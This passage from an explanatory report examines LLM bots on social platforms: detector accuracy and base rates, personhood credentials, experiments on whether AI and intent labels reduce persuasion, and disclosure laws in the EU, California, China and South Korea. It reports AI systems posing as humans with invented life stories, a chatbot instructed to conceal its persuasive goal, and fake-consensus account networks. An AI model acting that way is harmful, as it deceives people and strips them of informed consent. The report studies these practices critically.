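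Existing detectors trained on older data did worse. None classified more than 56 per cent of the accounts correctly, and one flagged every account as a bot. La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment and combined them with the human reports. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that were bots, and recall is the share of bots that were flagged.

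| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| Most accurate single detector, retrained | 73.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Several retrained detectors combined | 83.1% | 67.5% | 77.7% |
| The same combination with human reports | 87.1% | 67.5% | 79.5% |

People and detectors agreed little more than chance would predict about which accounts were bots, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. However, adding human reports to the combined detectors raised precision by only four percentage points. Retraining the detectors helped more, but it requires accounts already known to be bots, which a platform would not have at the start of a new campaign. User reports could supply some of these accounts. When La Gatta and colleagues retrained detectors daily on reported accounts, performance usually improved, although it sometimes fell when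 the reports were too few or too unreliable.

The method also gave more weight to reports from participants who had been right more often. A platform could do this only if it regularly checked a sample of each user's reports.

### Why most flagged accounts may belong to people

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if bots are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1 per cent of them are bots. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the humans.

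- Bots flagged: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500
- Humans flagged: 0.02 × 990,000 = 19,800
- Total flagged: 29,300

Only 9,500 ÷ 29,300, or about 32 per cent, of the flagged accounts are bots. If the platform suspended all of them, it would silence two people for every bot. Yet the detector classifies 98 per cent of all accounts correctly, about as many as TRACE-Bot did in its tests. (A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent of them.)

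The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of accounts that are bots. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 4% | 38,000 | 19,200 | 66% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

Nobody knows what share of accounts are LLM bots. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate from before LLM bots existed that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts showed bot-like characteristics. According to Porcelli, Meta estimates that about 4 per cent of its monthly active users are false accounts, but a person may run a false account by hand. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites an estimate that bots produce roughly 20 per cent of social media conversation about global events. A small number of very active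 accounts could produce that much, so the figure doesn't show how many accounts are bots.

Researchers cannot easily use detectors to measure how many accounts are bots, because the detectors' mistakes distort the count. In the example with 1 per cent bots, a researcher who counted the flagged accounts would conclude that almost 3 per cent were bots. On a platform with no bots, the same detector would still flag 2 per cent of the accounts.

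Base rates also matter when interpreting the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues. The precision, recall and accuracy of their best combination imply that roughly half the accounts in that test were bots and that the method wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the humans. If only 1 per cent of accounts on a platform were bots, the same error rates would reduce the method's precision from 87 per cent to about 7 per cent.

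A second check can help a great deal. If the platform in the example ran the 29,300 flagged accounts through another test with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, 9,025 bots and only 396 people would fail both. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because someone who posts on a strict schedule in stiff, formal English might look automated to both tests.

How a platform treats flagged accounts therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit asks accounts that show signs of automation to prove that a person is present, for example with Face ID or a passkey, and may restrict those that fail. This check is much less disruptive for a wrongly flagged person than a suspension. But Face ID or a passkey shows only that someone is present, not that they wrote the posts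 or have no other accounts.

### Proving that a person is there

Proof-of-personhood schemes ask people to show that they are human, so that platforms do not have to recognise bots. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge modern cryptography. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential, which the holder can use to sign up to services under a different pseudonym at each. The services cannot link these pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help, but each service can recognise a second registration by the same person or refuse to let a banned user return.

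Porcelli proposes a version based on the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer their residents:

1. The wallet proves to an issuer that its holder has a government identity record.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of digital tokens without seeing them, much as someone might sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
3. The person's browser spends one token at each website that asks for proof.

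The token shows the website that a trusted issuer has vouched for someone, but not who that person is. The issuer cannot tell where the person used the token. In this design the website doesn't get a lasting pseudonym, which protects privacy better but makes it harder to keep out someone who has broken the rules. The limit on tokens per person would work only once the wallets prevent people from registering repeatedly with the issuer.

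Neither scheme shows who wrote a post. A person can obtain a credential and hand the account to an LLM agent. Adler and colleagues accept this and argue that the main benefit is limiting scale. One person could still run one deceptive account, but the developer in the swimming pool dispute would need forty credentials for forty fake residents, though people might sell him theirs. Porcelli reports that members of Idena, an earlier scheme that tested them all at the same time to check that they were human, rented their credentials to others.

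### The costs to privacy and anonymity

Checking that someone is human is easier than checking that they have not registered before. The second check requires the issuer to compare each newcomer with a record of everyone already enrolled, and that record creates much of the privacy risk.

World, a private scheme formerly called Worldcoin, verifies people by scanning their irises. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face and converts the iris pattern into a code, which the system compares with earlier ones. World says it has verified about 18 million people. Several regulators have objected. The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase, once the decision became final, iris codes that it had collected between July 2023 and December 2024 and still stored for comparison. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris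 scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* reports that Thai authorities suspended the scans and demanded the deletion of data from 1.2 million people. The local operator paused its service but planned to challenge the decision in court.

World's developer, Tools for Humanity, has since changed the system and says that users now keep their own biometric data, which is anonymised once it leaves the Orb. Spain's data protection authority, AEPD (2026), warned the company that the iris code still appears to be biometric data, because its purpose is to establish that a person is unique. It also found that the company's documents had not resolved whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, including whether a less intrusive method without biometrics could be used. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) notes that the warning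 was a precaution, not a finding that the company had broken the law.

A government identity record avoids the iris scan, but people without the right documents or a suitable phone could lose access to sites that require proof, and whoever issues the credentials gains power over who may speak. Adler and colleagues also worry that dissidents who post anonymously may stay silent if they doubt the cryptography or fear that the government can trace the credential, even if the system is secure.

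### Do labels make a message less persuasive?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the simplest form of disclosure. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

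The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the labels made no statistically significant difference. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with an uncertainty range from about −1.7 to +2.0. Most participants who saw the AI label believed it, but they found the message just as accurate and were just as willing to share it.

The label's wording may have weakened its effect, since "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected factual errors and chosen policies that few people have firm views on.

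Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested conversations and added a second kind of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

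- The control group saw no notice.
- The AI-identity group saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated.
- The intent group saw the same notice, and the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
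| None | 12.6 points |
| AI identity | 13.1 points |
| AI identity, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

A notice disclosing only that AI was involved made practically no difference to how far people's views shifted. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8 per cent of the people who saw the notice remembered it. A notice that also disclosed the intent and instructions behind the AI roughly halved the shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that this protection depended on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

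People in the intent group were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they silently argued back more. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0. On a real platform, some people might read such a notice and never start the conversation. The experiment could not measure this because everyone had to complete two rounds.

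### Why intent mattered more than identity

The likely explanation is that the AI-identity notice gave people information they already had. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98 to 99 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30 per cent of the control group remembered seeing a label that was not there. By contrast, few people could have guessed the chatbot's instructions.

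However, this cannot explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues. Among their participants who saw no label, only 31 per cent thought an AI had written the message, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many people new information, but it still had no clear effect. Perhaps the source matters little when a message relies on facts and reasons, which readers can assess regardless of who wrote them.

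The intent card may also have put people off more by revealing that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal than by revealing the goal itself. Participants in all three groups knew that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the control group had a good idea of its purpose before the card added the details. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole, so they cannot separate the two effects. An open campaign, whose chatbot had no orders to conceal its goal, might lose less of its influence by publishing its instructions.

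Explicit warnings do not always reduce an AI's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI notice again had no significant effect on how people saw the system. Warnings that the AI was sycophantic lowered trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but hardly changed how far people accepted its advice. The intent card may have worked better because it named the exact conclusion to be wary of, whereas people warned about sycophancy have to distrust an answer they already find agreeable.

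### Why a social feed may be different

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result does not show whether labels are useful in feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post. In a feed, a label identifying an account as AI can tell readers something new. It should matter most when a bot's influence depends on who readers think is speaking.

Some of the undisclosed bots on r/ChangeMyView based their arguments on invented lives. If a bot posing as a surrogate mother were labelled, readers would know at once that its testimony was false, whereas a label would make little difference to how they read a list of facts about surrogacy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, suggests that the bots may have succeeded partly because they could invent personal stories. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for labelled messages that try to sound human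 and personal, but they did not test any such messages.

Labels could also weaken a false impression of consensus. If all forty of the developer's accounts carried an AI label, residents would stop counting them as neighbours, even if they still found some of the arguments convincing. An experiment that shows each person a single message cannot detect this benefit.

Evidence from feeds and articles gives modest support to labels at best. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels about AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels about the harm a post might do were better at discouraging sharing.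 In the chatroom experiments with ArgumentBot, disclosing that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference.

Suspicion alone may not protect people either. Proma and colleagues' bot shifted people's beliefs even though about half of those who met it recognised that a bot was involved. But they did not compare a labelled bot with an unlabelled one, and the bot gave accurate information, which people had good reason to accept from any source. Nobody has yet run the most relevant experiment, which would take bots that invent experiences and pretend to be many people, and randomly label some of them.

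### What disclosure can do besides reduce persuasion

A label can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's opinion. Willison called the idea that a research bot's fake anecdote might have influenced him "abhorrent", because he takes part in online discussions in good faith. His objection does not depend on how much his opinion changed. People may reasonably want to choose whether to argue with a machine, and they cannot consent to it if they don't know the account is a bot.

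Disclosure can also make someone answerable for a bot's behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit announced that permitted automated accounts would carry an "[App]" label on their profiles from 31 March 2026, and that developers could register their bots to receive it. Registration gives the platform somebody to contact when a bot misbehaves. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to a personhood credential, so that a service could tell when several agents belong to the same person and suspend them all without learning that person's name.

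Disclosing a chatbot's intent adds some public accountability. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it after they saw the chatbot's instructions. A notice that the chatbot was an AI had no such effect. But operators could lie about their intent, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

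*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less as a result. If bot operators expect a similar loss of trust, some may prefer not to disclose that their accounts are bots, even when they have no harmful purpose.

### When only some bots carry a label

Labelling some bots may make the others more credible. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are bots and none is labelled. A reader who knows these figures would give any account a 10 per cent chance of being a bot. If the operators of 80 bots then label them, only 20 of the 920 unlabelled accounts, or about 2 per cent, are bots. The reader now has good reason to trust an unlabelled account more, which benefits the operators of those 20 bots, probably including those with the most to hide.

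*Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment with images that provides some evidence of this effect. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims that the pictures illustrated. But people also became more receptive to false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. They apparently took the label to mean that the claim was false, although it only described how the picture was made.

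A platform could try to close the gap by labelling every account its detector flags, but in the earlier example this would wrongly label 19,800 people as bots. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) warns that an incorrect label can lead people to see human content as machine-made.

Adler and colleagues expect personhood credentials to have the opposite effect. If most trustworthy agents show that a real person is behind them, an agent that shows nothing looks suspicious. An undisclosed bot looks like an ordinary person when only bots are labelled, but it stands out when people and their declared agents carry proof. Everyone who cannot obtain a credential or does not want one also stands out.

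## Which rules oblige a bot to say what it is?

A bot cannot owe a legal duty, so each rule places the duty on the bot's developer, its operator, or the platform that displays its posts. In the European Union, the duty usually applies whenever people interact with an AI, while California's law applies only if the operator means to deceive them for one of two purposes.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

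Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and bring it into use under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A company that builds and runs a bot is both. The table summarises the duties most relevant to bots, based on the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

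| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI | The AI is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing and insubstantial changes |
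| 50(4), first part | Deployers who create deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | A lighter duty for obvious art, fiction and satire |
| 50(4), second part | Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is artificial | A human has reviewed the text and somebody has editorial responsibility |

Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. All the duties in the table are therefore now in force.

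The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. The rule applies even to a single exchange, including one that the bot starts. People must receive notice that the bot is an AI by the time they first interact with it. A sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague name such as "assistant" does not count. The bot must also say that it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

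The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. In the swimming pool dispute, the forty fake residents would have to name the property developer. But Article 50(1) only requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that telling them this is enough. The European Commission (2026) approved the guidelines' content in July but postponed their formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

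Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction. If a person has a model write comments and then posts them by hand, readers are interacting with that person, so the duty does not apply as it would if the model posted them itself. The European Commission warns that an operator cannot avoid the duty just by making human review possible. A person must properly review the messages and send them. People who read a thread without replying are not interacting with the bot either, although they would also see a label on the account.

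It is also unclear whether bots must label their likes and shares. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, written before the article applied, warned that people could mistake an agent's likes for human opinion and that the duty to label them was unclear. The Commission's guidelines count actions as a possible form of interaction, but the exchange must have a "conversational or responsive character", and a bot that only likes posts may not meet that test.

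### When an AI is obvious

A provider does not have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. An average member of the audience likely to encounter the system must have almost no doubt that it is an AI, and general awareness that bots exist is not enough. A human profile picture makes the AI less obvious.

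The Commission's examples of obvious AI include a code-review assistant available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including children and people with little experience of AI, can use the system. On this interpretation, hardly any bot on a large social platform would qualify for the exception, however famous it was.

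### Text on matters of public interest

The second part of Article 50(4) covers text that a deployer publishes to inform a fairly large, open audience about matters of public interest, which include local politics. Opinions count as information. One of the European Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision.

The assistant that summarised the swimming pool debate for the local newspaper would probably need a label under this rule. The newspaper could leave the label out if an editor reviewed the substance of each summary, including at least its facts, and the publisher took legal responsibility for it. This makes somebody answerable for errors, but it is weak protection against bias, because an editor could confirm every fact in a summary and still miss that it presents one side a little more warmly.

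People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have none of the deployers' duties. A resident who asks a chatbot to write a post about the pool does not have to label the post. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity or acts for a business. It never covers the company that provides the chatbot.

### Duties of large platforms

A platform that only carries other people's posts is not a deployer under the AI Act, and the Commission merely encourages it to preserve the labels on those posts. The platform's main duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA). Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines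 for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

The DSA does not require these platforms to label every bot. It lists prominent labels as one possible measure against deceptive images, audio and video, but that item does not mention text. The general duty to manage risks can still cover networks of text bots. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* reproduces the Commission's December 2024 announcement of proceedings against TikTok after Romania's presidential election. The proceedings partly concerned the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of the service.

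The system depends heavily on platforms assessing themselves. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* examined the elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and called the results sobering. A platform may have little commercial reason to look hard for risks that its own features create.

### Political advertising

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and disclose who paid for them and how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. The rules cover messages designed to influence elections, referendums, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations, including local ones.

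The Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, limit its effect on bots. The labelling rules do not cover posts that users upload without paying the platform to place or distribute them, unless a third party paid the user. They also exclude political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Work that an organisation does in-house is subject only to the separate rules on targeting.

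Suppose the town in the swimming pool dispute holds a referendum and the developer hires a firm to post against the plan. The firm's posts are probably political advertising, so they need a label that names the developer. If the developer's own employees run the same forty accounts instead, the labelling rules probably do not apply, even though residents see the same posts.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the Regulation does not govern AI chatbots as such. But they propose it as a better model than a plain AI label, because it requires advertisers to disclose who is behind a message. A similar rule could require the operator of a persuasive bot to disclose the bot's sponsor and instructions, even if nobody had paid for the posts.

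### California's law on deceptive bots

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act has applied since July 2019. As enacted, it prohibits an operator from using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the operator intends to do all of the following:

- mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity
- knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication
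- encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or influence a vote in an election.

An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account on which all or substantially all of the posts or actions do not come from a person. It covers large public platforms but does not require them to find or label bots.

These conditions leave out much of the behaviour that worries researchers. A bot that argues for basic income in general may not be trying to influence a vote in any particular election. The same is true of fake residents who campaign against a swimming pool when the council will decide without a ballot. An account run partly by hand may fall outside the definition. Even when the rule covers a bot, a prosecutor would have to prove the operator's purpose, which does not show in the posts.

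Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a federal bill, the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, in 2018 and again in 2019. It would have made platforms require users to disclose automated accounts, and would have restricted the use of deceptive bots by candidates and parties. Congress did not pass it.

### Why companion-chatbot laws address another problem

Twelve American states have newer laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

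All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most also protect minors, for example from sexual content or features that encourage emotional dependence. These duties address the harm that a long relationship with a chatbot might do to its user, not false impressions of public opinion. A user who opens a companion app normally knows that the character is artificial.

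Most of the laws cover only humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define chatbots more broadly, to include any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Read literally, this could include a bot that argues with people on a social platform. But every law except Hawaii's exempts business or other narrow uses, so a bot that fits the broader definition may still be exempt. The rule most relevant to undisclosed bots is in Washington's law, which requires providers to prevent a covered chatbot from claiming to any user that it is human.

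### Labelling rules in China and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add visible labels in specified situations and hidden labels in file metadata. People who post such content must declare it. Platforms must also check for AI-generated content. They must label a file as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, and as suspected AI if they find other signs of AI.

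This gives platforms a much more active role than the EU's Article 50 does. Text is still difficult to label, because copying a comment from a chatbot into a social media post doesn't carry over any file metadata. The platform then depends on the user's declaration or on its own detector, which may wrongly label a person's writing as AI-generated.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service uses generative AI and to label its output, with clearer notice for realistic deepfakes. These duties fall on businesses that offer AI products and services, so a person who uses a chatbot to write posts is not the law's main target.

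Both regimes focus on where content came from. Labelling a comment as AI-generated does not show readers that the same operator controls thirty-nine other accounts in the thread.

### Rules at X, Meta and Reddit

Platforms can set stricter rules than the law and enforce them without proving intent in court. X's developer policy has long required people who run bots through its programming interface to identify the account as a bot and say who is responsible for it. Reddit has labelled registered automated accounts since March 2026 and may ask for proof that a person is using a suspicious account.

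X is also developing labels for individual posts. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company showed examples in November. An automated system would indicate whether and how a post involved AI, with enough detail for the post's author to challenge a mistake. X hopes to use those challenges to improve the detector. As of 11 November, the labels were a test, not a general requirement.

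Meta's latest changes limit the reach of some unlabelled AI content. According to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook announced in December that it would stop recommending realistic AI-generated images, video and audio if the creator had not labelled them. Creators can add the label or ask for a review. If they repeatedly fail to label such content, Facebook may restrict their whole profile or Page. Facebook is also introducing an "AI-generated Page" tag and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without it. Instagram has similar rules on unlabelled content.

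These penalties give honest creators a good reason to label their work, but the new rules on reach cover images, video and sound. A bot that posts only text under an ordinary photograph could avoid them. Removing an account from recommendations may also have little effect on a bot that reaches people by replying to popular posts.

### How the rules apply to four bots and tools

The table applies the main rules to four cases. "DSA" means that a very large platform may have to assess and reduce the risk, not that it must label the bot.

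| Case | Article 50 of the AI Act | Other EU rules | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert campaign bot | AI notice required | DSA; advertising rules if somebody pays for the posts | Only if it deceives people to make a sale or influence a vote |
| Researcher's undisclosed bot | Exempt if scientific research is its only purpose | Data protection law | Normally no |
| Platform's declared assistant with a slant | AI notice required, and the label can satisfy it | DSA | No, because it discloses that it is a bot |
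| Tool that rewrites users' posts | Machine-readable mark for substantial changes | DSA, though its application is uncertain | No, because a person runs the account |

The covert campaign bot breaks the most rules. Its operator might argue that it is not a provider, because it does not put the system into service under its own name. That reading would reward the use of false names, and the operator would still have a deployer's duties. Since the accounts publish opinions on local politics and nobody takes editorial responsibility for them, their posts would probably need labels under Article 50(4). If the bots were deceptive enough to cause significant harm, the AI Act's separate ban on manipulative systems might also apply. To enforce any of these rules, the authorities must first find out who runs the bot.

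The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation. Hidden bots like those that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView could therefore be exempt today. The Act has a separate exemption for pre-market testing, but it does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company cannot rely on it when testing a product on real users before launch.

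The research exemption does not override data protection law or research ethics. The Zurich software inferred people's political orientation from their posts, and EU law gives information about political opinions special protection. The researchers also broke a much simpler rule, the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. This ban protected members' right to know more directly than Article 50 would have.

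A declared assistant such as Grok can comply with Article 50 and still be biased. X publishes Grok's instructions, which made the audit of "Explain this post" possible, but Article 50 does not require this. The AI Act would classify an assistant as high-risk if the company intended it to influence votes, but an unintended slant would not meet this definition. High-risk systems have heavier duties, such as risk management and bias testing, which the 2026 amendments postponed.

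### Is biased editing lawful in the EU?

Most of these rules do not cover a tool that rewrites posts, because a person is still the author and readers interact with that person. The European Commission exempts tools that correct grammar or make minor stylistic changes from the duty to mark their output, but the exemption does not cover rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. LinkedIn's former post-improvement feature would therefore probably have needed a machine-readable mark, while its newer proofreader probably does not. Ordinary readers cannot see this mark, and it does not show in which direction the tool changed the text.

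Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased editing is problematic but legal in the EU. They examine several possible objections under the AI Act:

- Providers of general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for a slant in edited posts.
- Providers of the largest models must reduce systemic risks, but a slightly biased edit does not appear to be serious enough to count.
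- The high-risk rules cover systems intended to influence votes, which is not the stated purpose of a writing tool.

The argument about the AI Act is convincing, because none of these provisions clearly prohibits a model from nudging a lawful opinion in one direction. A provider could mark every edited post correctly and still shift the opinions in all of them the same way.

The position under the DSA is less certain. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased edits as a systemic risk, partly because the edits need not be false or misleading. But the duty to protect civic discourse covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", which are not limited to falsehoods. A regulator might therefore have a case if it could show that a widely used tool was moving public debate. The researchers say that evidence of a causal link is missing.

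### Free speech and anonymity

The constitutional objection is strongest in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine against a woman who had distributed unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Someone who uses a bot to write political messages could claim the same protection. California's law is probably easier to defend than a duty to label every bot because it targets only deception, but for the same reason it does not cover many bots.

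Labelling a bot "automated" does not reveal anybody's name or prevent the bot from posting. Readers learn one fact about the account and can still consider its arguments. This argument for labelling works well when the operator adds the label voluntarily or a platform gives it to a registered bot. It works less well when a platform has to decide which unlabelled accounts are bots, because an anonymous person may then have to prove they are human or accept a false label.

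The EU's expectation that agents disclose whom they represent conflicts more directly with anonymity. A dissident might use a commercial agent to post under a pseudonym. This use may be personal and therefore exempt from deployers' duties, but the company providing the agent must still design it to make the required disclosures. If the Commission's guidance meant giving a real name, the agent could expose its user. Regulators could avoid this by accepting "a private individual" as an answer, while requiring companies and political campaigns to give their names.

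Yardimci (2025), in a doctoral thesis on political bots and the AI Act, notes that the bots' effect on elections remains unproven. That is a good reason to be cautious about bans or compulsory identity checks, but a weaker objection to a short notice that an account is a bot. Such a notice restricts very little and can be justified by people's interest in knowing whether they are arguing with a machine.

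### Enforcement across borders

EU law applies to some operators outside the EU. According to the European Commission, a foreign deployer has duties if it foresees that people in the EU will see the output, which can be the case when it posts a deepfake on the open internet. But an authority in Germany, for example, may be unable to identify a covert operator in another country, and that country's government may refuse to help or may be running the campaign itself.

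Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit. An influence firm with a turnover of €1 million would face a maximum fine of €30,000, which it might treat as a business expense.

Regulators can still act against companies within their reach. Model providers can close accounts, and platforms can remove the bots even if nobody identifies the person behind them. Anyone may complain to the national authority, so residents who suspect a fake campaign do not need to investigate it themselves.

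This approach depends on governments being willing to confront large technology companies. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that they will be, given the companies' opposition to EU rules and the current political tension over those rules. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA. Part of the case concerned X's blue tick, which users could buy without meaningful identity checks, making it harder to judge whether an account was authentic.

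## How can an operator test and limit a bot?

A bot can meet every legal labelling requirement and still favour one side, so an operator who wants to avoid this has to check for bias voluntarily. Suppose the local newspaper in the swimming pool dispute wants its assistant to reply to readers' comments as well as summarise them. The main risk is unintended drift towards one side, and tests before release can find much of it. Design limits and checks after release reduce the harm from whatever the tests miss. These measures do not restrain the developer's firm with its forty fake accounts.

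### Asking each question both ways

The cheapest test is for biases in the model itself. The newspaper lists the contested topics the bot is likely to encounter, writes a claim and its negation for each, and asks the bot many times how much it agrees with each statement, on a scale from −2 to +2. The test should use the bot's full instructions and the same interface it will use in public, since both can change its answers.

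Two short calculations then separate a lean on the topic from a habit of agreeing:

lean = (average for the claim − average for its negation) ÷ 2

tendency to agree = (average for the claim + average for its negation) ÷ 2

If the bot averages +0.9 on "The town should build the pool" and −0.3 on "The town should not build the pool", it leans 0.6 towards the pool and has a tendency to agree of 0.3. Brockers and colleagues scored Mixtral's answers on free will at +1 for both versions of the statement, which gives a lean of 0 and a tendency to agree of 1.

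A handful of runs is not enough to estimate a bot's average answer precisely. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10 answers has a margin of error of about 0.6, and the average of 100 has one of about 0.2.

The experiments by Brockers and colleagues support this test, because a model's direct answers usually, though not always, matched the direction in which its discussions drifted. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that direct questions probably miss subtler biases that appear when a model edits other people's posts. The questions are best for finding topics that need a closer look.

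### A mirrored-post test

For a closer look, the newspaper writes pairs of comments like the posts the bot will answer. The comments in each pair take opposite sides but match as closely as possible in length, tone and strength of evidence. The bot answers each comment in a fresh conversation. Raters who cannot see the original comment then judge whether each reply favours the pool, opposes it or does neither.

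Here are invented results for 200 pairs:

| Bot's reply | To comments for the pool | To comments against the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the comment | 84 (42%) | 60 (30%) |
| Neutral | 100 (50%) | 116 (58%) |
| Opposes the comment | 16 (8%) | 24 (12%) |

The bot supported comments in favour of the pool more often, by 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance from one test to the next, is

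√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin, about 9 points, so the true difference probably lies between 3 and 21 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the slant could be trivial or serious.

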